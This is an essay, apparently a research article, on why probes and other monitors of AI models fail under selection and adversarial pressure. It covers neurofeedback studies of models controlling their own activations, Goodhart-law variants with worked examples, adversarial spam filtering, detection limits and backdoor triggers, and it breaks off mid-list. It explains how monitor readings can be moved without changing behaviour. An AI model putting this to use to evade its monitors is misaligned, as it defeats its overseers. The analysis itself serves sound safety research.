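A brain can adapt to an instrument within a few sessions if the readings have consequences for the animal. In *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity* (1969), the neuroscientist Eberhard Fetz recorded from single neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys and delivered a food pellet when a chosen neuron fired rapidly. The monkeys usually heard or saw a signal that followed the neuron's firing rate. After several sessions, they could raise a newly recorded neuron's rate by 50% to 500%. *Closed-loop fMRI at the mesoscopic scale of columns and layers* describes a later experiment in which a monkey learned to control two neurons separately. Fetz's monkeys differed from passive specimens because their reward depended on the electrode's reading, much as a model's reward can depend on a probe's score.

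One might conclude that a brain can learn to produce any reading that earns a reward. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, found otherwise. Two monkeys moved a cursor on a screen using only the activity picked up by 85 to 91 electrodes in their motor cortex. The decoder worked in two steps. It first condensed the firing counts u into ten numbers z, which captured how the neurons naturally rose and fell together, and then turned these into a cursor velocity v. Leaving out smoothing over time,

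z = A u and v = B z

The natural patterns occupy only a small part of the space of all possible firing patterns, and Sadtler and colleagues call this part the intrinsic manifold. Once a monkey could steer well, they changed one of the two steps. After a change to B, the monkey could regain control by using its existing patterns for new movements, but after a change to A, it had to produce patterns outside the intrinsic manifold.

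The monkeys recovered good control in the 42 analysed sessions with a changed B, but improved far less in the 54 with a changed A. When the original decoder was restored after a change to B, they briefly steered badly, which suggests that they had learned the new one. They showed no such after-effect following a change to A. Sadtler and colleagues checked that the two kinds of change were equally disruptive at first and required similar adjustments from individual neurons, so neither of these factors can explain the difference in learning.

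In 2026, Erica Busch and colleagues reported a similar limit in people. Volunteers in an MRI scanner steered an avatar through a virtual world with their brain activity, according to the Swanson School of Engineering's *A Pittsburgh discovery about learning comes full circle* (2026). The volunteers adapted quickly to a new decoder that used their natural patterns but made little progress with one that required other patterns.

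The structure of a system therefore limits how it can adapt. A system can most easily change a monitor's reading when the monitor measures something the system can already vary freely. However, these limits apply to a few hours of practice. Sadtler and colleagues suspect that many days of training could expand the manifold, and training can change every weight in a neural network. Their result is a better guide to what a trained model can do within a conversation than to what gradient training can do.

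### Neurofeedback for language models

Neurofeedback shows people a live measure of their own brain activity so that they can learn to change it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted the method to models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They picked a direction in the activations and ran a model on short descriptions of moral and immoral acts. Each sentence received a label, 0 or 1, according to how far the model's activations pointed in that direction. The model then saw many labelled sentences in its prompt, with no explanation of what the labels measured, and had to do one of three things:

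- In the reporting task, it predicted the label of a new sentence.
- In the explicit control task, it wrote a sentence that should earn a given label.
- In the implicit control task, the researchers supplied the sentence, so the model could change only how it processed the words.

One of the directions came from a probe that separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, which are ordered by how much activations vary along them from sentence to sentence, starting with the most. The models learned to report the moral direction fastest and most accurately, and they did better on early components than on late ones. Control followed roughly the same order. It was stronger in larger models and deeper layers, and much weaker when the researchers supplied the sentence.

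Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can report and control only a small part of their activation space, which they compare to the intrinsic manifold. They recommend that monitors read directions that models control poorly. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because developers want to monitor properties with a clear meaning, and meaningful directions were the easiest for models to control. A model may find it nearly impossible to move the 512th component, but monitoring that component doesn't help if it carries no information about harm.

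A model that writes a kind sentence to earn a "moral" label is not evading measurement, because its behaviour has changed along with the reading. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) raises a further objection. Anyone who read the labelled examples could guess that label 1 went with good deeds, so a model could succeed by continuing the pattern in the text, without any access to its activations. Supplying the sentence for the model does not fully remove the problem, because the model may still prepare a kind sentence of its own, and its activations may reflect that preparation.

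Aoki and colleagues therefore removed the examples. Four models repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns, with instructions to maximize a score that was their only feedback after each turn. In some sessions the score rewarded a high probe reading, in others a low one, and in a third group it was random. On the sentiment data, the probe's reading at the middle layer rose in all three conditions, so a rise by itself was no evidence of control. The researchers instead tested whether the final reading, or the model's own description of the sentence, differed in the rewarded direction. It did in 45 of 120 combinations of model, dataset, layer and measure, but every effect was small, and more than half of the 45 came from the sentiment data. A model had to discover what the score measured as well as change it, so a failure could mean that it did not work out the rule.

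Baldelli and colleagues partly address this doubt with their fixed-sentence experiments. In some sessions with safety monitors, they told the models which property the monitor detected and suggested a way to move the score. Neither these hints nor letting the models reason before each reply helped. A monitor's score on the same sentence also drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. The largest lasting effect of real feedback was about one point, so for these models ordinary drift is a far bigger problem than models controlling their scores.

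The evidence on reporting is somewhat stronger. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced part of a model's internal state with a state that encoded an opposing belief, without changing the text. The model's report shifted with the internal state, which would not happen if the report depended only on the text. So a model may be able to report a state that it can barely control.

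### People and their classifications

In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), the philosopher Ian Hacking distinguished interactive kinds from indifferent kinds. Members of an interactive kind can become aware of how they are classified and behave differently because of it, as people with a psychiatric diagnosis sometimes do. Experts may then have to revise the classification, which Hacking called a looping effect. Quarks are an indifferent kind because they have no awareness of being classified and are not changed by it.

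In an earlier essay, *Making Up People* (1986), Hacking argued that what happens to tuberculosis bacteria depends on whether people use a vaccine against them, but not on how people describe them. The malaria and chlamydia cases challenge this view. What happened to each strain depended on which infections a test classified as positive, and the strains it misclassified became more common. Hacking could answer that the drug affects the microbes, while the classification only determines which infections are treated. In *Interactive Kinds* (2010), Muhammad Ali Khalidi disagrees with Hacking more generally, arguing that classifying nonhuman things can also change them, even if they are unaware of it.

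Khalidi's broader notion is more useful for judging a monitor, because a test that guides treatment can lose its value whether or not the organism is aware of anything. Awareness still matters because it lets a system respond without a history of selection. In *Lying in the Scanner*, Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2010) detected deception from individual participants' brain scans with 100% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 33% when participants resisted.

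### What restored the diagnostic tests

Swedish laboratories found the chlamydia variant because someone took an odd statistic seriously. As *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology* recounts, chlamydia cases in the county of Halland fell unexpectedly by 25%. Researchers there ran the routine Abbott test alongside another test, which looked for a gene on the chromosome, and 13% of the samples were positive only on the second one. (Held-out monitors serve the same purpose for neural networks.)

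Abbott and Roche released redesigned tests in 2008. Abbott added a second stretch of the plasmid as a target, and Roche added the chromosomal gene. Swedish laboratories had already begun switching to methods that detected the variant, and *Repeat infection with Chlamydia trachomatis* reports that recorded cases rose from 32,555 in 2006 to 47,099 in 2007.

A second target helps because a microbe that loses only one still tests positive, and its carriers still get treatment. In the model above, the factor for such a microbe is 1 − s, so it gains nothing from the loss. It would have to lose both targets to escape treatment.

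The malaria tests show how this protection can fail. Some HRP2 tests also react to a similar protein, HRP3, which accidentally gives them a second target. But 41 of the 50 Eritrean patients had parasites without the HRP3 gene, including all 31 whose parasites lacked HRP2. The Ethiopian survey proposes that HRP3 deletions arose several times independently, and that testing and treating then strongly favoured parasites that also lost HRP2. A second target offers little protection if it is already disappearing, and a test that gives only one combined result will not reveal the loss. The alternative malaria tests detect pLDH, which the parasite uses to get energy from sugar and presumably cannot lose as easily.

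Even well-chosen targets need checking. In 2019, laboratories in Finland found chlamydia samples that tested negative on the Aptima Combo 2 test, a different product from the ones that had failed in Sweden. *The Finnish New Variant of Chlamydia trachomatis with a Single Nucleotide Polymorphism* traces the failure to a one-letter change in the genetic sequence that the test targets. In 2021, the World Health Organization's malaria advisers called on countries to keep monitoring HRP2 deletions and to change tests where appropriate. Eritrea had already changed its tests, and *Epidemiology of mutant Plasmodium falciparum parasites lacking histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes* (Mihreteab, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports a repeat survey of its parasites two years after the switch.

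## Why does a good indicator fail once systems are selected on it?

Economists encountered this problem decades before anyone fitted a probe. In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped estimate how much money people and firms in Britain would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it to argue for ending direct limits on bank lending. If demand for money was predictable, officials could manage the money supply through interest rates alone.

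Britain dropped the limits in 1971. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, then grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and his equation for it broke down within a couple of years. He attributes much of this to the rule change itself. Banks could now compete for deposits, and they raised the rates they paid until some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money straight back. The equation for narrow money kept working. Similar equations performed poorly in most developed countries in those years, almost always worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

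At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart joked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes the sentence as a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Most people now know the law in the wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which is punchier but omits the words "tend to".

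The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar law while working on the evaluation of social programmes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that he arguably did so before Goodhart. Campbell held that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. In a teaching experiment in Texarkana, for example, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test scores taught the pupils the answers.

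Robert Lucas, another American economist, published a more theoretical argument in 1976. Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues (2017), in *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, quote his summary of it as a "single syllogism". The coefficients of an economic model summarise how people make decisions, and people's best decisions depend on the policies they face. A change of policy therefore changes the coefficients, so a model fitted under the old policy predicts the effects of a new one poorly.

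Goodhart reported a pattern, and Lucas supplied a mechanism for it that applies to any change of policy, even if nobody has made the indicator a target. Campbell added that the activity behind the indicator is damaged too. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the Lucas critique but is somewhat more general, because officials who have set a target may also change their own behaviour to claim success.

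All three carry over to probes. A probe's weights are coefficients that a researcher estimated under one training procedure, and if developers then train on the probe's score, they change that procedure. Lucas's argument assumes people who work out their best response, but gradient training makes the coefficients depend on the procedure without any such reasoning inside the network.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that break the relationship between an indicator and what it is meant to measure, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart. Several can operate at once, but they call for different remedies.

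### Regressional Goodhart: selecting for error

Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models and releases the one with the lowest monitor reading. Write the reading as

M = X + e

where X is how harmful the model really is and e is the monitor's error. Let X and e be independent, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. M then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The lowest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, so the chosen model has an expected reading of

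−3.24 × 1.41 = −4.6

The model's harmfulness X and the monitor's error e have the same distribution and are added with equal weight, so on average each contributes half of the selected model's score, and the expected X is −2.3. The model is much less harmful than average, but half of its apparent advantage is error. With a perfect monitor, the selected model would have an expected X of −3.2.

The correction is easy if the developer knows how much X and e vary. With variances σ²(X) and σ²(e), the expected harmfulness of a model with reading M is

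E[X | M] = M × σ²(X) / (σ²(X) + σ²(e))

*Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because the remedy is to "just use Bayes". But the remedy improves only the estimate. If the correction halves every reading, for example, the ranking stays the same and the developer still releases the same model. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

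The real share of the gain depends on how much the candidates differ in harmfulness as well as on the monitor's error. If the 1,000 models hardly differ, say with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the monitor's error still has a standard deviation of 1, the real share falls from 50% to about 4%. The monitor is no noisier than before, but most of the variation in its scores now comes from error, so selecting on the scores mostly selects for error.

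Selection also weakens the correlation between reading and harm among the selected models. In the original example, the correlation is 0.71 across all models but only 0.30 among the 1% with the lowest readings. Neither the monitor nor the models have changed, but the monitor is now a poor guide for choosing among the models the developer is considering.

To compare this selection with other kinds, one needs a measure of pressure. Researchers commonly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probability after selection and its probability before. For choosing the best of n candidates, it is

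log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms and no ties. The derivation is short. Let u be the share of all possible models that a given model beats. Before selection, u is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After selection, its density is n × u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 candidates must all have done worse. The average of the logarithm of this density is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u is −1/n.

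| Candidates | Pressure | Expected reading | Expected harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | −3.5 | −1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | −4.6 | −2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | −6.9 | −3.4 |

In this case, real safety keeps rising as the developer tries more models, though more and more slowly, and half of the gain in the score is always real. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the error is normally distributed.

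### When the error has heavy tails

The even split depends on the normal distribution. A normal variable is about 10^16 times less likely to be near 10 than near 5, so a total of 10 nearly always comes from two moderate values. Extreme values are less rare in a heavy-tailed distribution. For example, the density of Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom falls off roughly as the inverse fourth power. An error near 10 is then only about 14 times less likely than one near 5, so an extreme reading nearly always comes from one extreme error.

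Suppose the monitor's error follows this distribution while X stays normal. A model with a reading of −20 then has an expected X of about −0.2, while a model with a better reading of −40 has a worse expected X of about −0.1. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* calls this the strong form of the law, in which the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top values if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

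Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what happens in the limit. They treat high readings as the desirable ones, and the result for low readings is the same with the signs reversed. As the threshold t for an acceptable reading rises, the expected X of the cases that pass returns to the ordinary average of X, provided that:

- X and e are independent.
- X has a finite mean.
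- The error is subexponential, which means that P(e₁ + e₂ > t) / P(e > t) approaches 2 for two independent errors e₁ and e₂. When two errors add up to something huge, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it.
- The tail of X is sufficiently lighter than the tail of e. For some power p greater than 1, t^p × P(X > t) / P(e > t) approaches 0.

Under these conditions, a developer who selects for ever more extreme readings ends up with models no better than a random pick. But the expected X of the models that pass grows without limit as the required reading rises if the error e has very light tails, X is independent of e, and X has a finite mean but no upper limit. The tails are light enough if P(e > t + 1) / P(e > t) approaches 0 as t grows, as it does for normal error.

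Whether the monitor's error is independent of X matters as much as how heavy the tails are. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which X is standard normal and the monitor is perfectly accurate when X is outside the range from −1 to 1, but has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 inside it. The monitor is right on average at every value of X, and its errors have light tails. Still, the expected X goes to 0 as readings become more extreme, because an extreme reading is more likely to come from a mediocre case with a large error than from a truly extreme case. A monitor that is reliable on clear cases and unreliable on borderline ones could behave like this.

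The same paper looks for heavy tails in two reward models, networks that score answers in place of human raters. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, though one of the three samples was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about reward models but is weak evidence about probes, which have different errors. Light tails also don't guarantee a good outcome. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that optimizing hard against small reward models eventually reduced true quality, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that those models' errors depended on quality.

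A common safeguard in reinforcement learning is to penalise a model's KL divergence from its original version. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when the reward has heavy tails. Suppose a model gives an answer that scores 10,000 once in every 1,000 answers and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 10. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such high scores were already not very rare, so making them slightly more frequent adds little divergence.

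Limiting the score prevents this, since no single answer can then earn an enormous reward. It does not help a developer who picks the lowest of 1,000 readings, because squeezing all the scores into the range from 0 to 1 keeps them in the same order, so the developer still picks the same one.

### Extremal Goodhart: leaving the tested range

So far the relationship between reading and harm has been the same everywhere. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system into a region where the relationship itself is different. Suppose the true relationship, ignoring noise, is

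X = M − 0.04M³

A researcher who tests models with readings between −1 and 1 will find that harmfulness, X, practically equals the reading, M, because the last term never exceeds 0.04 in that range. Selecting for lower readings reduces X at first, but X reaches its minimum of about −1.9 at a reading of −2.9 and rises as readings fall further. At −5 the model is no safer than average, and at −6 it is considerably worse, with an X of 2.6.

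Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this kind of failure, in which somebody has fitted too simple a relationship, from cases in which the process generating the readings changes. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Correcting for regressional error doesn't help in either case, because the data that would reveal the problem lie outside the tested range. *Embedded Agency* compares the two variants to interpolation and extrapolation. One remedy is to select less hard, by accepting a model with a fairly low reading instead of the lowest. In the example, a developer should stop at −2.9 but could learn that number only by testing models beyond it.

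Probes can fail badly on data unlike their training examples. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied probes that detect harmful requests and found that they had learned trigger words and the phrasing of instructions instead of harmfulness. Simple methods that count short runs of words did about as well. In the paper's 2025 preprint, accuracy was above 98% on examples like those in the training data but fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on data from other sources. Some probes got almost every case wrong, when random guessing would have got half of them right.

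These failures came from an ordinary change of dataset, not from selection against the probes, so they show only that the relationship was local. Selection can do more harm because it favours cases that a probe misses, which a change of dataset may or may not include. Someone who chooses inputs deliberately can also search for the worst of these cases.

A linear probe may give an average score to a harmful request in unusual wording, even though the request's activations lie far from anything in the training set. Checking for suspiciously low scores would then miss the request.

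### Causal Goodhart: moving the reading alone

A reading can predict a behaviour without influencing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives an example: informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to score length. Training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. In Manheim and Garrabrant's most extreme case, a teacher changes the grades in the register, so the grades no longer track learning.

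A probe can rely on a direction in the activations that carries information about a behaviour but does not cause it. For example, some internal state might cause both the harmful answer and a trace that the probe detects. Removing the trace would then lower the probe's score without changing the answer.

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested how often a readable direction also has an effect. The experiment covered four kinds of task and six sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, each at eight points in training. At every size, a probe could read the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest of these points, with an AUROC of at least 0.990. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured the change in the model's preference for the right answer over the best wrong one. For comparison, Xun also added random directions of the same size at the same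 place.

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, pushing along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing along random directions. In four early combinations it made the answers worse, and in one it made them better. As training went on, the variable became up to 57 times more prominent along the probe's direction, but pushing along that direction still had almost no effect.

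A probe can be useful for observing a passive specimen even if the behaviour it detects does not depend on the probe's direction, just as a barometer is useful even though moving its needle does not change the weather. But training against the probe pushes the activations away from that direction. If the behaviour does not depend on it, training can change the probe's reading without changing the behaviour.

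The result calls for caution because Xun tested only one simple edit at one layer, and does not conclude that steering is impossible. The tasks involved no deception or harm, and a repeat on another model family, OLMo-2, showed the same pattern only weakly. A network may also store the same information in several places, so editing one of them has little effect even though the information matters. In that case, training could remove the information from the place the probe reads and leave the other copies intact, so the probe could still fail as a monitor.

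### Adversarial Goodhart: someone else's goals

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with goals of its own. That party might be a user who rewords a blocked request, or a model that has information about its monitor and some tendency to act on it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) states that the effect was not expected in its experiments because the models were too weak to plan such strategies, and that its findings might not hold for stronger models.

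The best-known example is the story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. Before the bounty gave people a reason to breed them, the number of dead cobras was a fair sign of how many cobras people had hunted. Similarly, a team of developers whose bonus depends on low probe readings has a motive to drop awkward test cases, much as Goodhart's officials had a motive to present their targets as met.

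Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a subtler case, in which the other party does not tamper with the measure. Suppose a supplier knows which probe a developer will use to choose among models, and offers models in which a hidden flaw appears only where the probe reads too low. Even if the flaw and the reading are unrelated across all possible models, a developer who looks for low readings among the models offered is more likely to choose a flawed one.

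When there is an opponent, the relationship still fails in the ways the other variants describe, but the failure is found faster. An opponent can search for errors instead of waiting for them to turn up among the candidates by luck, and can search again after the developer repairs the monitor.

### How far does the law reach?

Strathern's wording makes the failure sound certain, whereas Goodhart claimed only a tendency. In his own case, the equation for narrow money survived, although the Bank had not made narrow money its main measure. Economists also disputed how far the Lucas critique applied in practice. Goutsmedt and colleagues describe how younger Keynesian economists, among them Alan Blinder and Olivier Blanchard, tested whether the coefficients of their models had shifted in the 1970s, as Lucas's argument implied, and concluded that they had not. Older Keynesians accepted the logic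 but asked when the effect was large enough to matter. Edmond Malinvaud, for instance, argued that people take account of a change in policy only if it affects them directly.

That reply would be weak for a network under direct pressure, since the probe's score can affect every update. It is more plausible when the monitor has little influence on which systems are kept. If a developer uses a probe once, to choose between two finished models, the formula above gives a pressure of only 0.19.

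A measure can also remain useful when people are openly gaming it. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyses a linear predictor whose subjects can inflate its inputs at a known cost. If the predictor gives an input a weight of 2, and inflating that input by an amount a costs the subject 2a², the subject's net gain is 2a − 2a². This is greatest at a = 0.5, so the prediction is too high by 1. In general, with weight β and cost (c/2)a², the best inflation is β/c and the bias is β²/c. Because everyone inflates by the same amount, the statistician can subtract the bias and predict as well as before, though the subjects still bear the cost of manipulation that gains them nothing.

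The remedy requires the statistician to know how difficult manipulation is, and the simple subtraction requires it to be equally difficult for everyone. Neither condition is likely to hold for a network. Nobody knows in advance how much a given shift in the activations will reduce performance, and the reduction probably differs from one input to another. Large weights also attract more manipulation, which is a reason to prefer predictors that spread their weight over many features.

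A limit on the error gives stronger protection. If e for the 1,000 models could never fall outside the range from −1 to 1, a model with a reading of −4.6 would have an X of −3.6 or lower. This would be true whether the developer found the model among 1,000 candidates or a billion, and even if gradients had passed through the monitor, as long as the limit still held at the end. The question for any monitor is what could enforce such a limit.

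An indicator could remain reliable under selection if it were causally tied to what it indicates. For example, a malaria parasite could evade a test for the enzyme pLDH by losing the enzyme only if it could survive without it. A monitor for a network would be equally robust if the harmful behaviour could not occur without the activity the monitor measures, because lowering the reading would then require removing the behaviour.

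Steering experiments like Xun's can help rule out directions that plainly lack this bond. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a pass shows only that the network uses the direction with its present weights. Training changes the weights and may produce the same behaviour without the direction. The bond has to hold for every way of producing the behaviour that training can reach without losing too much performance, and no test on the finished network can establish that.

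## Why can a detector that is accurate on average fail against chosen inputs?

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Most methods of learning from data assume that the source of the data does not depend on the classifier, as if it were a passive specimen. Spammers broke this assumption by rewriting their emails until they got through. Methods that track gradual changes in the data don't solve the problem, because they still assume that the source doesn't change in response to the classifier.

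The filter in the game is a naive Bayes classifier, which works much like a linear probe. It weights each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights, and blocks the email if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer knows the weights and looks for the cheapest way to bring the total below the threshold. If an email is 5.8 points over and each innocent word lowers the total by 0.5, adding twelve such words is enough. The spammer makes the changes only if they cost less than a delivered email is worth.

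Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They built a second filter that accounts for the spammer's strategy.

| What the spammer may change | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
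| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter classified 96.7% of unaltered messages correctly. Once the spammer could add 20 words, the filter missed all the spam and still blocked two legitimate messages, so the mailing list would have been better off with no filter.

For each email that arrives, the second filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into that email. It therefore becomes suspicious of an email that scores just under the old threshold and contains many words typical of legitimate email. The filter worked very well, but Dalvi and colleagues had given it exact knowledge of the spammer's costs and strategy. When they let both sides keep adapting, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels.

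### What test accuracy measures

A test set measures average-case error, the chance of a mistake on a case drawn at random. A spammer does not draw cases at random, so the filter's success depends on its worst-case error. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines both for a classifier f, an input x and its correct label y. In words and symbols:

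average-case error = P( f(x) ≠ y )

worst-case error = P( f(x̂) ≠ y for some x̂ within distance ε of x )

In both lines, x is a random case. In the second, an opponent may replace x with any x̂ within distance ε of it, so one bad point in that range is enough for a failure.

Two monitors with the same test accuracy can have very different worst-case error rates. Suppose that users can word any harmful request in 1,000 ways. Monitor A misses 1% of requests however they are worded and always catches the rest. Monitor B misses every request in ten of the 1,000 wordings and catches every request in the others. Both miss 1% of random test cases. Against a user who can find the best wording, A still misses 1% of requests, but B misses all of them. The user doesn't need to know anything about B, since random rewording succeeds after about 100 attempts on average.

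A bigger test set of the same kind would only make the estimate of the 1% more precise. To tell A from B, a developer has to test many wordings of the same request. Even then, a search that finds no failure may not have been good enough.

### Random and chosen shifts of the activations

The gap between average error and error on chosen inputs is especially wide for a linear probe because activation vectors have so many entries. If the vector has d entries and the probe's weight vector w has length 1, a random shift of length s typically changes the score by s/√d, while a shift of the same length along −w lowers it by s. For d = 4,096, the second change is 64 times as large.

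If w and u both have length 1, a shift by s in the direction u changes the score by s(w·u). If u is random, the squares of its d entries add up to 1 and every direction is equally likely, so the average of (w·u)² is 1/d and the typical change in score is about s/√d.

Suppose a harmful request scores 1 above the threshold. The probability that a random shift removes the flag is less than one in a trillion at length 8, about 0.07% at length 20, and 16% at length 64. But a shift along −w that is slightly longer than 1 removes the flag every time. A developer who adds random noise of length 20 and finds that the flag remains in 99.93% of trials has learned almost nothing about whether it would remain after a shift one-eighteenth as long in the worst direction.

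Blind selection falls between these extremes. The most favourable of 1,000 random shifts typically lowers the score by about s/20, and the most favourable of a million by about s/13. A gradient gives the worst direction at once, which is why direct pressure is so much more forceful than picking from random variants. (For a probe that is not linear, the gradient of its score takes the place of w, and the same calculation holds for small shifts.)

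Two things make real cases less extreme. First, if w lies along one of the directions in which activations vary most, ordinary variation moves the score by more than s/√d, which makes noise a somewhat better test. Second, users can change activations only through the words they choose, and there may be no wording that keeps a request harmful and moves the activations along −w. Training is less constrained because it can change how the network turns the same words into activations.

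### What chosen errors cost in coding theory

Engineers who design error-correcting codes have studied the same contrast, between random and chosen errors, since the mid-twentieth century. A code adds redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can recover it even if some bits flip from 0 to 1 or back in transmission. Claude Shannon assumed that bits flip at random, while Richard Hamming assumed only a limit on the number of flips, so an opponent could choose which bits to flip.

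If each bit flips at random with probability p, the best possible rate is 1 − h(p), where

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If an opponent may flip any share p of the bits, the classical guarantee is a rate of 1 − h(2p).

| Share of bits flipped | Rate with random flips | Guaranteed rate with chosen flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0 |

The factor of 2 arises because an opponent needs to flip only half of the positions where two valid transmissions differ to make them indistinguishable. If they differ in 40% of their positions, flipping half of those, 20% of the total, produces a string equally far from both, and the receiver cannot tell which one the sender meant. So if the opponent can flip a share p of the positions, any two valid transmissions must differ in more than a share 2p. At p = 25%, they must differ in more than half of their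 positions. So few long strings are that far apart from one another that the rate falls to zero. Random flips rarely concentrate on the positions where two valid transmissions differ.

The 0.03 rate is guaranteed, but the best possible rate may be higher. A bound from 1977 limits it to about 0.08, still far below 0.28. As *The Honeycomb Framework for Code Bounds* (2026) recounts, the best general upper bound stood for almost five decades until an OpenAI model improved it in 2026. *Binary code rate bounds via classical-quantum channels* (Alrabiah and Guruswami, 2026) also improved on it. The lower bound has changed only in minor terms.

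Making the problem slightly easier recovers most of the lost rate. If the receiver may return a short list of candidates instead of a single message, codes exist with rates close to 1 − h(p) even against chosen flips. *Explicit Capacity-achieving Codes for Worst-Case Additive Errors* (2009) gives codes that reach such rates when the opponent must choose the flips without seeing the transmitted bits. The worst case depends heavily on what the opponent can see, which is a reason to keep a monitor's readings away from the process shaping the system.

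The comparison with probes is inexact in one respect, because engineers can choose valid transmissions that are far apart, while someone fitting a probe has to take the network's activations as they are.

### Is it easier to detect an altered input than to classify it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier err, such as a photograph with a few imperceptibly changed pixels. Designers have often hoped to avoid these errors by rejecting suspicious inputs, because detecting that a photograph has been altered seems easier than working out what it originally showed.

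In coding theory, detecting errors is easier than correcting them, but only by a factor of two, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr proved a similar result for classifiers. A detector here is a classifier that may also reject an input. It succeeds on a case if it labels the original input correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε. Tramèr shows how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects an input and succeeds at least as often against alterations up to ε/2.

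The new classifier runs the detector on the input it receives, x̂. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses it. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all points within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for that point. Suppose the detector succeeds on the original input x. The search then always finds such a point, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Every point in the search is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so any label the detector gives there is correct.

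The theorem holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Its construction requires a search that is far too slow for a neural network, so it doesn't yield a practical classifier. A converse theorem shows that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε, though the detector is equally slow.

Tramèr used the result to check published claims. One detector for a standard set of small photographs had a claimed success rate of 75% at distance 2.9. That would imply a slow classifier with 75% success at distance 1.45, where the best existing classifier reached 30%. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors Tramèr examined implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Even a slow classifier that good would have been a breakthrough, because the known obstacle to robust classifiers seems to be a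 lack of data rather than computing power. It is more likely that the claims were too high because most of the designers had tested their detectors on a fixed set of attacks. Later researchers broke many of these detectors. Detectors with a mathematical guarantee did not show the same anomaly. One reached 37% success at twice the distance at which a guaranteed classifier reached 39%.

Many of the detectors were internal monitors that applied a statistical test to a network's activations, but this did not protect them against chosen inputs. For monitors of harmful requests, the theorem is more a warning than a limit, because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two wordings of a request.

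### Recognising an input that triggers planted behaviour

An opponent may also alter the model. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on certain rare inputs, called triggers, and normally everywhere else. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. Their game has four steps:

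1. The attacker chooses a yes-or-no function f and the distribution from which inputs come.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* that disagrees with f at x* but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
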